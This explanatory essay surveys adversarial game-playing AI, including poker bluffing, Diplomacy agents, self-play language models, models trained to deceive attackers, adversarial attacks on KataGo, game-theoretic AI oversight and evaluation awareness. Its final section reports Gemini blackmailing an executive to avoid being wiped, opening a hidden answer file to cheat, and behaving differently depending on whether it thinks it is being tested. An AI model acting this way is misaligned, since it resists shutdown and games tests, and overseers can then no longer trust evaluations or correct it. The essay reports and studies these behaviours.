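A poker player also has to consider what each bet reveals. Suppose the pot holds $100, and a player with either an unbeatable hand or a worthless one bets another $100. An opponent who calls risks $100 to win $200. If the player never bluffs, the opponent can safely fold every time. If half the bets are bluffs, calling earns the opponent $50 on average. If a third are bluffs, calling and folding earn the same on average, so the opponent gains nothing from knowing the player's strategy. A player therefore has to balance the probability of bluffing against the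 probability of betting with a strong hand, as Facebook AI explains in its announcement of Pluribus.

Pluribus does this by tracking how likely it would have been to reach the current situation with each possible hand. It works out a balanced strategy for all of these hands together before taking the action that the strategy gives for its actual hand. To allow for opponents who change their approach later in the hand, its search lets each player switch between four strategies: Pluribus's basic strategy and three versions of it that favor folding, calling or raising, respectively. A lopsided plan does badly in this search because an opponent can usually exploit it by switching to one of the four.

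In 10,000 hands against groups of five professionals, Pluribus won an average of 4.8 big blinds (compulsory opening bets) per 100 hands, which Brown and Sandholm consider a very high win rate. The program did not adapt to its opponents' habits. In effect, it models what an observer could infer from its bets without modeling any particular observer. It therefore wins less from weak players than a program that exploited their mistakes would. Brown and Sandholm chose this design because exploiting an opponent usually makes a player exploitable in turn, and because existing methods needed too many hands to learn an opponent's weaknesses.

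### Playing with people in Diplomacy

Hiding one's intentions is less useful in a game that requires allies. In Diplomacy, seven players compete for control of Europe. They negotiate in private, then reveal their moves at the same time, and success depends on persuading others to help.

A program that only imitates recorded Diplomacy games predicts human moves well but plays worse than strong players, because it copies mistakes and does not look ahead. In 2021, researchers at Facebook AI trained an agent called DORA purely by self-play, without any human games. It reached superhuman strength in a two-player version of Diplomacy, but in the full game its style of play was incompatible with that of agents that had learned from people. Self-play can settle on any convention that works among copies of the same agent, much as a country can settle on driving on the left or the right. Even a skilled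 agent can then do badly among players who follow a different convention.

A method called piKL, which researchers at Meta and MIT published in 2022, combines the two approaches. It searches for strong moves but penalises moves that people would be unlikely to make. In simplified form, the probability of action a is

$$\pi(a) \propto \tau(a)\, e^{\,Q(a)/\lambda}$$

where τ(a) is the probability that a human would choose the action, Q(a) is its expected value according to the search, and λ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose people choose move A 80% of the time and move B 20%, but the search finds that B is worth 1 point more. With λ = 10 the program plays B 22% of the time, with λ = 1 it plays B 40% of the time, and with λ = 0.25 it plays B 93% of the time. This is the same formula that can make a preference-tuned model expect too little retaliation, except that Q measures how well the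 move works against other players and not how highly a rater would score it.

In Diplomacy without messages, piKL predicted human moves about as accurately as pure imitation and played much better. In 2022, Meta combined it with self-play, and two of the resulting agents ranked first and third in a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants. Cicero, from the same year, could also negotiate. It predicted everyone's moves from the board and the conversation, used piKL to plan its own, and wrote messages that fitted the plan. Over 40 games in an anonymous online league, it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game.

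### Self-play for language models

Cicero kept its language model separate from the algorithm that planned its moves. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) instead trained language models directly through self-play. One model played both sides of tic-tac-toe, a simple negotiation game and Kuhn poker, a version of poker with three cards. It received a score of 1, 0 or −1 at the end of each game.

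In tic-tac-toe the first player has an advantage, so raw scores would partly reward the model for moving first. SPIRAL corrects for this by subtracting the average result for the game and role from each score. Without the correction, the models gradually stopped writing out their reasoning and their performance fell.

Training on all three games raised the average score of a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning from 34.0% to 44.5%. A copy trained to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model reached 39.7%. Training against a fixed opponent, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, helped less. The learner's win rate against Gemini rose from 0% to 62.5%, but its reasoning scores levelled off once it had found strategies that worked.

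In self-play, the model won 51% to 52% of games against recent versions of itself throughout training. Liu and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the opponents stayed challenging as the model improved. A model that cycled through strategies without improving overall could have the same record, so its improvement outside the training games is better evidence of progress.

The experiment provides less evidence about handling adversaries. Across six games against Gemini 2.0 Flash, self-play raised the average win rate from 18.7% to 59.5%. But an instruction-tuned model without this training won 57.6%, and it did better than the self-play model in the negotiation game, winning 46.2% to the latter's 33.2%. Much of the gain may therefore have come from learning to follow rules and reason through a problem rather than from learning to anticipate an opponent.

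### Keeping old opponents

SPIRAL's models play only against their current selves. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) tested whether keeping past opponents helps. They used Core War, a game in which programs share a computer's memory and try to make one another crash. The language model GPT-4.1 mini proposed changes to the programs, and an evolutionary algorithm kept the versions that fought best.

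They first evolved a separate program against each of 294 programs written by people. Together, the evolved programs beat or tied 96.3% of the human-written ones. But each evolved program beat or tied only 27.9% of them on average, because it had adapted to a single opponent.

In the main experiment, each round evolved a new program to beat the champions of earlier rounds. Over successive rounds, the champions beat or tied a growing share of human-written programs not used in their training, and one beat or tied about 85% of them. When each new program faced up to ten past champions instead of only the latest, the number of rock-paper-scissors cycles among the champions fell by 77%.

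Champions from separate runs also came to fight more alike, although their code remained different. An adversary might therefore be able to anticipate the strategy by running the same procedure. Kumar and colleagues could also partly predict a program's performance from its code, without running any battles. A linear formula fitted to numerical summaries of the code explained 46% of the variation in how many human-written programs each one could beat or tie.

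### Learning to work out who the opponent is

The past champions in Digital Red Queen are frozen, so the new program never faces one that changes its code between battles. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained agents that had to adjust to each other during a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against a simple opponent defined by five randomly chosen probabilities: its chance of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The agents were not told which kind of opponent they faced.

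In one version of the method, a sequence model learns to predict records of play, including actions, observations and rewards. The agent uses the model to simulate how the game might continue after each action, and favours actions that lead to higher rewards. It then plays more games, adds them to the records and retrains the model. The model still learns by prediction, but unlike a corpus, the records include other agents' replies to the learner's recent behaviour.

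The agents learned to identify a simple opponent and find a good response to it within a single game. They also learned to cooperate with each other. When Weis and colleagues told the agents whom they were facing, or removed the simple opponents, the agents ended up defecting against each other.

The explanation involves *extortion*, a kind of strategy that William Press and Freeman Dyson described in 2012. With the same payoffs as in the earlier prisoner's dilemma (3 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, and 5 and 0 when only one defects), an extortionist could use these rules:

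| Previous round | Extortionist's chance of cooperating |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| Only the extortionist cooperated | 1/2 |
| Only the opponent cooperated | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

If an opponent always defects, both it and the extortionist get 1 point a round. If it always cooperates, it gets about 1.9 and the extortionist gets about 3.7. An opponent who looks for its best response will therefore cooperate, even though the extortionist takes most of the gains.

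Weis and colleagues froze an agent that had learned to adapt to simple opponents and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort it. When they trained two extortionists against each other, each pushed the other to cooperate more, until both cooperated most of the time. Agents that already know whom they face don't need to adapt during the game, so an opponent cannot push them this way.

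Earlier methods built in assumptions about how the opponent learns. LOLA, for example, calculates how the agent's behaviour will affect the opponent's next update, but Yu and colleagues point out that it requires the opponent's learning algorithm. The agents in this experiment did not need that information, but they played only one game with two actions, and every learning agent they met had trained in the same way.

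The result also shows that adapting to an opponent's behaviour gives the opponent a way to control the agent. Pluribus does not have this weakness because it never adapts to its opponents.

### Rewarding an accurate model of an attacker

In *Playing Along*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model directly for understanding its adversary. In their task, ToM for Steering Beliefs (ToM stands for "theory of mind"), an attacker tries to find out where someone works in a company. The attacker may already know the division, for example, and want the department and team. The defender has to convince the attacker of a false answer without revealing the true one. The defender does not know what the attacker knows, and it loses the attacker's trust if its lie contradicts that knowledge.

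The defender was Qwen3-14B, and the attacker was Gemini 3 Flash following a prompt. One reward was for fooling the attacker, meaning that the attacker ended the conversation believing a wrong answer and had learned nothing new that was true. The other was for correctly estimating what the attacker knew at the start. The table shows how often the defender fooled attackers who had some prior knowledge, and how accurate its estimates were across all scenarios.

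| Defender's training | Fooled the attacker | Estimated its knowledge correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 13.2% | 36.0% |
| Imitating its own successful conversations | 12.5% | 33.8% |
| Reward for fooling | 34.4% | 49.0% |
| Reward for correct estimates | 40.6% | 53.3% |
| Both rewards | 42.4% | 58.7% |

Each reward improved both abilities. This is stronger evidence of a connection than a correlation would be, because the researchers deliberately changed what they rewarded. The trained models learned to ask questions that revealed what the attacker knew, which helped with both tasks. Imitating successful conversations did not help at all, possibly because a lie that works on one attacker contradicts what another knows.

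Trained with both rewards, the small model did better against these attackers than Gemini 3 Pro (34.4%) and GPT-5.4 (26.7%), which were only prompted. When the test also included attackers with no prior knowledge, Gemini 3 Pro did better, scoring 57.8% to the small model's 51.3%.

Xiao and colleagues also tested the defenders on three kinds of attacker not used in their training. One repeated its questions from different angles, one knew about common tricks, and one pretended to know things it did not. The defender trained with both rewards fooled them 31.2%, 40.6% and 34.4% of the time, respectively. The defender trained only to fool did better against the bluffing attacker, at 45.8%. A defender trained directly against the bluffer fooled it 34.4% of the time, the same as the defender trained with both rewards, so a harder practice opponent did not automatically produce a better defender.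 Each figure comes from only about 100 conversations, so differences of a few points mean little.

These attackers adjust their questions during a conversation, but they don't learn from one conversation to the next. A real attacker who discovered that a stolen answer was false would be more careful next time.

### Whether practice opponents resemble real ones

Everything described so far depends on practice opponents behaving enough like real ones. In two-player zero-sum games, they don't have to if the agent plays an exact equilibrium strategy, because no opponent can beat it on average. In most other cases, the practice opponents limit how well prepared the agent is. Even self-play that produces superhuman Go programs can leave weaknesses, which attackers trained against those programs have exploited.

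Computer security is a good test because simulators leave out much of a real network, such as slow logins, actions that fail halfway and the traffic of ordinary users. In one case, policies trained in a simulator succeeded only 66% of the time in a more realistic copy of the network. In *FOE-Dreamer*, Du and Kiekintveld (2026) therefore trained a defender directly on eight networked computers running real software. The defender could isolate or reboot a machine, watch it more closely, plant a decoy or do nothing.

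The defender faced two kinds of attacker. A cautious one left a machine at the first sign of a decoy, while an opportunistic one often carried on if the target looked valuable. Decoys were enough to drive off the cautious attacker, but stopping the opportunistic one could require cutting off a machine that people were using. The defender couldn't see which attacker it faced, and normal user activity set off many of the same alarms.

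FOE-Dreamer learns a model of the network that separates the effects of the defender's actions from the activity of ordinary users. A third component summarises the attacker's recent behaviour. During training, the test network provides the attacker's next action and target machine, and the component learns to predict both from the alarms and the defender's own actions. After training, it needs only what the defender can see. The defender practises mostly inside the learned model, which saves time on the real machines.

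Du and Kiekintveld measured the total penalty for successful attacks and disruption to users, so lower numbers are better.

| Defender | Cautious attacker | Opportunistic attacker |
|---|---|---|
| FOE-Dreamer | 48 | 38 |
| Without separating user activity | 62 | 48 |
| Without the attacker model either | 78 | 58 |
| Rainbow, a standard learning method | 102 | 76 |
| Hand-written rules | 138 | 88 |

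The attacker model accounts for a reduction of 16 points against the cautious attacker and 10 against the opportunistic one. The 16 points are less than a third of FOE-Dreamer's lead over Rainbow against the cautious attacker. The comparison also favours FOE-Dreamer somewhat, because only its training used the record of the attacker's actions.

Although the computers were more realistic, both attackers still followed fixed scripts, and Du and Kiekintveld explicitly exclude attackers who learn from the defender's behaviour. The experiment shows that a defender can infer from noisy evidence which of two familiar opponents it faces. An intruder who knew about the system could behave like the cautious type until the defender relaxed its defences.

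Developers can reduce this problem by varying the practice opponents, as Weis and colleagues did, and by adding exploiters that search for weaknesses nobody thought to script. But an exploiter can only use the actions the simulation provides. If a simulated fraudster can only submit transactions, the bank's detector will never practise against one who phones the help desk and asks an employee to change a password.

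### Outcomes that arrive late

Games end quickly and have clear scores, but a business negotiation may take months, and its result may depend on much more than the negotiator's actions. Even in a game, it is hard to tell from the final score which actions were responsible. AlphaStar made thousands of decisions for each win or loss. It learned to predict the final result from each point in the game, so that a decision could get credit for improving the predicted result. During training, this predictor could also see the opponent's side of the game, which reduced the noise.

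AlphaStar also learned from far more games than FOE-Dreamer. Each of AlphaStar's 12 learning agents played 16,000 matches at a time. FOE-Dreamer trained for three days on eight copies of the network, with episodes of about eight minutes, so it could complete at most about 4,300 episodes.

Luck makes results harder to interpret. Pluribus won 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands, but the standard error was still 2.5 after 10,000 hands and a statistical adjustment that removed much of the luck. A company that negotiates 50 contracts a year could not detect such a small difference in skill from results alone.

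In other cases nobody can observe the outcome. Xiao and colleagues could reward the defender for fooling the attacker because the simulated attacker wrote down its beliefs, but a real attacker would not reveal whether it believed the answer. These difficulties limit Maloo's proposal to grade models on results, at least until developers have simulations good enough to supply the results. They also give developers a reason to reward accurate predictions, because they can check a forecast of the opponent's next move as soon as the opponent moves, long before anyone knows who won.

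### Learning to exploit

Training against adversaries can also teach a model to take advantage of people. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that someone could reverse the roles in their task and train a model to extract secrets. They argue, correctly, that language models can already mislead people without this training, but in their experiments the training made one model about three times as good at misleading an attacker who knew part of the truth.

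Weis and colleagues' agents learned to extort before they learned to cooperate. They began cooperating because each extortionist faced another that could push back. Someone negotiating with an AI system may be in a weaker position, closer to that of the frozen agent, which adapted during the game but never learned that the other side was taking advantage of it. Training an AI system only against equally capable ones would not show how it treats people who cannot retaliate.

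The training objective affects how serious this risk is. Training for worst-case return teaches an agent to avoid being exploited, and Pluribus plays this way without looking for its opponents' weaknesses. An agent trained for return against particular opponents is rewarded for finding their weaknesses. A developer can also use separate exploiters to test an agent, as AlphaStar's league did, and release only the agent. The developer still has to keep the exploiters secure, since they are trained specifically to beat the agent that everyone else is using.

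## Acting well when the adversary cannot be predicted

A player that cannot predict its adversary can still choose a policy that works reasonably well whatever the adversary does. Pluribus does this in poker by balancing its bets. A guard who has to protect two places at once faces a simpler version of the same problem.

### One guard, two targets

Suppose a thief would gain 4 from robbing a jeweller's and 1 from robbing a café. One guard can watch only one of them each night, and the thief gets nothing from a guarded target. After weeks of watching, the thief knows how often the guard is at each place, but not where the guard will be tonight. If the guard is at the jeweller's with probability p, the thief can expect 4(1 − p) from the jeweller's or p from the café, and will choose whichever is larger.

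| Guard's time at the jeweller's | Expected gain at the jeweller's | Expected gain at the café | Thief's best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |

The guard does best by spending 80% of the time at the jeweller's, which makes the two targets equally attractive to the thief. If the guard spent more time there, the thief would prefer the café, and if the guard spent less, the thief would prefer the jeweller's. The guard can choose this split without being able to predict where the thief will go.

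The schedule works only if the thief can't see where the guard is tonight. A thief who knew this would rob the other place and take 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6 on average. The guard would then do better to stay at the jeweller's every night and lose only the café. The guard also has to know what each target is worth to the thief. If a full safe makes the café worth 3 instead of 1, the thief takes 2.4 on average under the 80% schedule, but would take only 1.7 if the guard spent 57% of nights at the jeweller's.

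This is a small *Stackelberg security game*, in which a defender commits to a way of allocating limited protection and an attacker observes it before choosing a target. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US Federal Air Marshals Service, the US Coast Guard and Los Angeles International Airport have used such games to plan patrols, saving the government more than $100 million.

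Kim and colleagues propose using the same games to oversee AI systems. For example, a developer with few reviewers could recheck a random sample of the human ratings used in training, favoring the ratings that would do the most damage if falsified. A dishonest rater would rarely know the exact sampling rule, but they argue that it is prudent to assume an attacker does, because a rule that works against that attacker will probably work against one who knows less. They report no experiments and list estimating the payoffs as an unsolved problem. A developer who misjudges which ratings matter may recheck the most damaging ones too rarely.

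### What caution costs

The cautious policy gives up whatever the player could have won from a predictable opponent. Playing each move a third of the time only breaks even on average against the rock-paper-scissors bot that plays rock half the time. A program that played at random would win about half of its decisive matches against other programs. In *Rock Paper Scissors is not solved, in practice*, a hobbyist who wrote such programs reports that their best ones won about 60% to 65% of their matches against other people's programs, and that the top programs won closer to 80%.

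A player who wants some of this profit could play paper with an extra probability q and divide the rest equally among the three moves. With q at 0.3, that means paper 53% of the time and each of the others 23%. This gains 0.25q a round from the bot, but an opponent who adapts will play scissors and win q. If c is the chance that the opponent adapts, the extra paper pays only if

$$0.25q\,(1-c) > q\,c, \quad\text{that is, if } c < 0.2$$

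The size of q cancels out, so if the chance of an adaptive opponent is more than 20%, playing paper even slightly more often loses on average.

*Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* introduces better compromises than adding paper to uniform play, called *restricted Nash responses*. The player finds them by solving a modified game in which the opponent has to follow the predicted policy with probability 1 − c and can otherwise play as well as possible. The player doesn't know which is happening. Against the bot, the solution when c is between one ninth and one third is to play paper two thirds of the time, rock one third and scissors never.

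| Player's policy | Average result against the bot | Worst-case average result | Average result if c is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each move a third of the time | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Paper two thirds, rock one third | 0.167 | −0.333 | 0.067 |
| Always paper | 0.25 | −1 | 0 |

Rock is useful here because it breaks even against the bot and beats the scissors that an adaptive opponent would use against paper. Uniform play is best if c is above one third, and always playing paper is best if c is below one ninth.

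In two-player Texas hold'em, according to the same paper, these strategies were substantially more robust than best responses and still exploited the suspected tendency. But the player has to solve the whole modified game again whenever its prediction of the opponent changes. In a large game, that may take too long during play.

Estimating c may also be hard, because an adaptive opponent can behave exactly like the bot until it has something to gain. In *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games*, McCracken and Bowling avoid the estimate by setting a limit on how much the player is prepared to lose. An *ε-safe* strategy does at most ε worse than the safe value, even if the player's model of the opponent is completely wrong. With ε at 0.1, the best choice against the bot is to start from uniform play and move 10 percentage points from scissors to paper, which wins 0.05 a round. Playing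 paper 10% of the time and uniformly otherwise would win only 0.025 for the same risk.

*Safe opponent exploitation* is stricter. In *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, Jeary and Turrini (2023) define it as trying to exploit an opponent's mistakes while still guaranteeing at least the value of the game on average. One way a player can do this in a repeated game is to risk only what it has already gained from the opponent's mistakes.

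Suppose rock-paper-scissors had a fourth move that lost to the other three. An opponent who played it once would give 1 point to a player choosing at random among the three good moves. The player could then risk that point by playing paper for one round. Even if the opponent predicted this and played scissors, the player would do no worse than the value of the game. Ordinary rock-paper-scissors offers no such opportunity, because uniform random play earns zero on average against every opponent. Any lead comes from luck, and risking it would lower the player's expected total if the opponent predicted the move.

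Jeary and Turrini point out that these methods have worked in small games, where the player usually knows an equilibrium strategy in advance. In no-limit Texas hold'em, programs can only approximate one, so the player doesn't know exactly what it can guarantee.

### Defending against what the adversary wants

The guard's schedule works because the guard knows what the thief wants. Developers of image classifiers often make no assumption about what an attacker wants. An attacker can slightly change an image so that a classifier mislabels it, so in *adversarial training* developers train the classifier on the most damaging small changes they can find. This treats every mistake as equally valuable to the attacker.

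Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld (2024), in *Adversaries with Incentives*, argue that most attackers are more selective. An online seller, for example, wants a product to look more expensive than it is, not cheaper. They describe the attacker's incentives by a utility u(y, y′), the attacker's gain when an image of class y receives the label y′. An attacker with utility u adds whichever permitted change δ gains the most:

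$$\delta_u = \arg\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\; u\big(y, f(x+\delta)\big)$$

where x is the image, f is the classifier and Δ is the set of changes small enough to be allowed. The developer then chooses the classifier with the lowest error against the worst attacker in a set U of plausible ones:

$$\min_f\;\max_{u\in U}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(y, f(x+\delta_u))\big]$$

where ℓ is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct label. If U contains every possible utility, this is the same as adversarial training. If U contains only an attacker with nothing to gain, it is ordinary training. A developer who knows something about the attacker can choose a set in between.

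One of their experiments used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. The attacker gained only by making an animal look like a vehicle or vice versa. The table gives the percentage of images that one standard network labelled correctly.

| Training | No attack | Attacker who gains only by crossing categories | Attacker who gains from any mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
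| Adversarial | 79.8 | 67.4 | 45.5 |
| Against category-crossing attackers | 85.1 | 73.4 | 33.4 |

Knowing the attacker's incentives improved the defence and recovered some of the accuracy on untouched images that adversarial training had lost. The benefit was smaller when the attacker wanted confusions within a category, such as mistaking a dog for a cat. Accuracy against that attacker rose only from 49.6% to 52.5%, and accuracy on untouched images fell by about one point. The most damaging changes usually produce confusions of this kind, so knowing that the attacker wants such confusions rules out little.

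The last column shows each classifier's accuracy when the developer is wrong about the attacker's incentives. Against an attacker who gains from any mistake, the specialised classifier is right 33.4% of the time, about 12 percentage points less than the adversarially trained one.

Ehrenberg and colleagues also tried hedging, by training the classifier against the expected attacker part of the time and against randomly chosen attackers the rest of the time. Training more against random attackers reduced the losses when the expectation was wrong. But adversarial training still did better against the worst of the alternative attackers, even when the hedged classifier had trained only against random ones. Hedging worked better when the developer was wrong about the attacker's exact targets but right about the general kind. In one such case, a hedged classifier that did about 70% of its training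 against random attackers performed slightly better than the adversarially trained one.

A rough idea of what the adversary wants can be useful if it is right. An adversary who learns the developer's assumption can look for a profitable mistake that it doesn't cover.

### Regret when the opponent reacts

A player can also act without a model of the opponent by favouring the actions that have worked best so far. The usual measure of how well such a player learns is its *regret*, which compares its results with those of the best single action. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) shows that this measure can be badly misleading if the opponent reacts to the player's earlier moves.

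Let x_t be the player's action in round t, and let f_t(x_1, …, x_t) be its loss in that round, which can depend on everything the player has done so far. Over T rounds,

$$\text{regret} = \max_y\; \mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[f_t(x_1,\dots,x_t) - f_t(x_1,\dots,x_{t-1},y)\big]$$

$$\text{policy regret} = \mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(x_1,\dots,x_t) \;-\; \min_y \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(y,\dots,y)$$

Regret compares the player's action in each round with a fixed action y, leaving the earlier rounds unchanged. *Policy regret* compares the player's whole history with one in which the player had played y from the start and the opponent had reacted to that.

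In a prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier, the opponent cooperates until the player defects, then defects forever. A player who defects for 100 rounds gets 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other 99, for a total of 104. If the opponent's moves had stayed the same, cooperating would have earned 3 in the first round and nothing afterwards, so the player's regret is zero. But a player who cooperated in every round would have earned 300, so the policy regret is 196.

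A learner can even reduce its regret by provoking the opponent. Arora and colleagues describe an algorithm that finds an action after which the adversary always makes every option as bad as possible in the next round. If the algorithm repeats this action, its regret stops growing, because no alternative would have done better in those rounds. In their words, it is "merely learning how to make its competitors look bad." *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) likewise concludes that this kind of regret has no natural interpretation against an adaptive adversary.

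Low policy regret would be a better goal, but no algorithm can guarantee it against every adversary. Arora and colleagues prove this with an adversary who reacts only to the player's first move. A player choosing between two actions must start with one of them at least half the time. The adversary picks that action, and if the player starts with it, the player loses 1 in every later round. Otherwise the player loses nothing. The player's later choices make no difference, so its regret is zero, but its policy regret averages at least about half the number of rounds.

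The player can do much better if the adversary forgets. Suppose the adversary reacts only to the current action and the previous m. The player can take an algorithm with low ordinary regret and make it repeat each chosen action for a batch of τ rounds, then show it only the average loss for the batch. Only the first m rounds of a batch can still reflect what the player did before it. If the original algorithm's regret over J rounds is at most R(J), and τ is larger than m, the policy regret is at most

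$$\tau R\!\left(\frac{T}{\tau}\right) + \frac{Tm}{\tau} + \tau$$

For example, suppose R(J) is √J and m is 1. Over 1,000 rounds in batches of 10, the limit is 210, or 0.21 a round. Over a million rounds in batches of 100, it is 20,100, or about 0.02 a round. The player can use this method without knowing how long the adversary's memory is, but it has to play long enough for these per-round averages to be useful.

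This result compares the player only with someone who repeats one action forever, which would be a poor standard in rock-paper-scissors. It also gives no protection against an adversary who remembers everything, such as a supplier who never again offers a discount to a buyer who once gave in. Exploitability doesn't have this problem in zero-sum games, because it is measured against an opponent who responds as well as possible.

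### A weak player that beats superhuman Go programs

Nobody can compute an unexploitable policy for Go, which has about 10¹⁷² possible positions. Developers instead train programs by self-play and hope that few weaknesses remain. In 2022, researchers tested KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, for such weaknesses.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary by having it play a frozen copy of KataGo and learn only from its own side of the games. The adversary could run KataGo's neural network on any position, and it used the output to predict KataGo's replies when planning its own moves. This gave it a very good model of its opponent, while KataGo planned as if its opponent would play the way KataGo does.

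The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules. It was trained with 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo and won 99.9% of games against KataGo's network playing without search. The researchers then blocked this trick and trained a second adversary with about 14% as much computing power as KataGo. It lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

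The second adversary won 97% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions a move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any human. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, and the value of the game is zero, KataGo's exploitability was at least 0.94 out of a possible 1. The adversary still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined 10 million positions a move, which would take over an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

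The adversary beats KataGo but loses to amateurs, who lose to professionals, who lose to KataGo, so it is not simply a stronger player. This is the rock-paper-scissors pattern again, at a level of skill where some researchers had expected such cycles to be rare.

The adversary could consult KataGo's network, but its trick also works without that access. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from records of the adversary's games and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of his online games against a top-ranked KataGo program. He even won after giving it a nine-stone head start, an advantage with which a professional would almost never lose to anyone. By contrast, 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026, in Chinese) reports that the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, surprised the Go world in July 2026 by beating a newer KataGo 2–1 after *receiving* a two-stone head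 start.

A self-play program's strength against ordinary opponents therefore implied very little about its strength against an opponent trained to exploit it. The attacks don't show that this holds for every training method. This paper and a later one on defences both suggest that training in leagues, or methods designed to approach an equilibrium, like the one behind Pluribus, might do better.

### Attempts to fix the weakness

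In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new network that examined only 32 positions a move. But Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the improved networks, and it used a slightly different version of the attack to win 47% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions a move.

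In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later networks from KataGo's own training and two other defences by training new adversaries against each one.

| Defence | New attack | Adversary's win rate | Positions the defender examined per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo's own training, to December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 91% | 512 |
| KataGo's own training, to December 2023 | Ring | 65% | 4,096 |
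| KataGo's own training, to May 2024 | Larger, longer ring | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring around a very small group | 42% | 65,536 |
| A different kind of neural network | Ring on a crowded board | 78% | 65,536 |

In the gift attack, which was new, KataGo gives up two stones as if it could capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. The rule rarely affects the right move in ordinary games, so self-play gives the network little practice with it. The network's input did include the necessary information, since part of it marks the moves this rule forbids.

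In the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternately trained a defender to resist the latest adversary and an adversary to beat the latest defender. The final defender beat all the earlier adversaries, but the last adversary still won 42% of games against it after using about a quarter as much computing power as the defender. Another adversary, which had never played the intermediate defenders, used less than 5% of the defender's computing power and won 81% of games when the defender searched 512 positions a move. It won only 4% when the defender searched 4,096, so the defence had made the program harder to exploit.

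The third defence tested whether the weakness came from KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods. KataGo's developer had suggested that this might lead it to evaluate large rings wrongly. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a program based on a transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. It had the same weakness, and even the original adversary, which had not been trained against it, won 2.5% of games. They now think self-play itself is a likely cause, because the opponent evaluates positions in the same way as the learner, so training does little to encourage exploration of strategies that both evaluate wrongly.

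People see the different rings as minor variations on one trick, and a beginner can learn to defend against all of them. The programs seem to learn each variation more or less separately, which may explain why defending against any particular attack takes little computing power but stopping the next one is hard. In the nine rounds of attack and defence, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computing power as training the defenders. But a defender has to resist every variation, because an attacker needs only one that still works.

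Tseng and colleagues think a large enough collection of attacks might eventually cover the variations, if researchers can find more efficient ways to produce attacks. They also suggest letting the defender keep learning while someone is trying to exploit it. All of these adversaries trained against fixed programs, so they had as long as they needed to find a weakness. Similarly, a language model's defence that stops a fixed set of attacks can fail against attackers who see what it blocks and change their approach.

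In August 2026, after these tests, KataGo's public training run began using transformer networks for self-play. KataGo's developers describe these networks as stronger and more efficient than all the earlier ones. No one seems to have published an attempt to train an adversary against them. The earlier transformer program was much weaker, so its losses don't settle whether the new networks have the same weakness, but greater strength in ordinary games is little reason to think they lack it.

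## Predicting AI systems that know they are being tested

KataGo's record against ordinary players was almost no guide to how it would do against an opponent trained to beat it. Developers of language models make a similar inference when they predict a model's behaviour in use from its behaviour in tests. If the model recognises the tests, its behaviour may depend on what it infers the testers are looking for. A pass is then hard to interpret because, as *Where we are on evaluation awareness* points out, many policies could pass the same tests and still behave differently in use.

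### What Gemini took the tests to be

Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that Gemini 3.1 Pro often did not behave better when it recognised a test, though people commonly assume that models do.

The team used three published sets of scenarios. In 400 runs, Gemini did jobs in which the goal conflicted with ethical rules. As administrator of a clinic, for example, it had to make the patient records 100% complete before an audit, and then found that some data were missing. In 60 runs, it had to guess a secret number from unreliable hints, on a computer where it could also open the file containing the answer. In another 100, it played a company's AI that the chief technology officer was about to wipe, and it had read emails that it could use to blackmail him.

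A second model read Gemini's reasoning and judged whether Gemini clearly treated the scenario as invented and, if so, what it took the scenario to be. Gemini acted unethically almost as often when it clearly treated the scenario as invented as it did overall. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 reliably refused to act unethically in the same scenarios.

The average hid opposite effects. Gemini misbehaved less when it thought it was in a safety test or a trap, and more when it thought it was in a simulation or a puzzle with a hidden trick. Even when it recognised a safety test, it acted unethically about a quarter of the time. In one such run, it suspected that its alignment was being tested but became too absorbed in what it called "an incredibly clever puzzle".

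This is only a correlation, and Gemini might have chosen an action first and then found a description of the situation that excused it. But telling Gemini that it was in an alignment test eliminated the unethical behaviour in these scenarios. That suggests its beliefs about the situation affect its behaviour, although the message also revealed what the testers wanted. Telling Gemini not to cheat in the number game did not fully stop it from cheating.

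A model's overall rate of misbehaviour therefore depends on how it interprets its situation:

$$P(\text{misbehaves})=\sum_f P(f)\,P(\text{misbehaves}\mid f)$$

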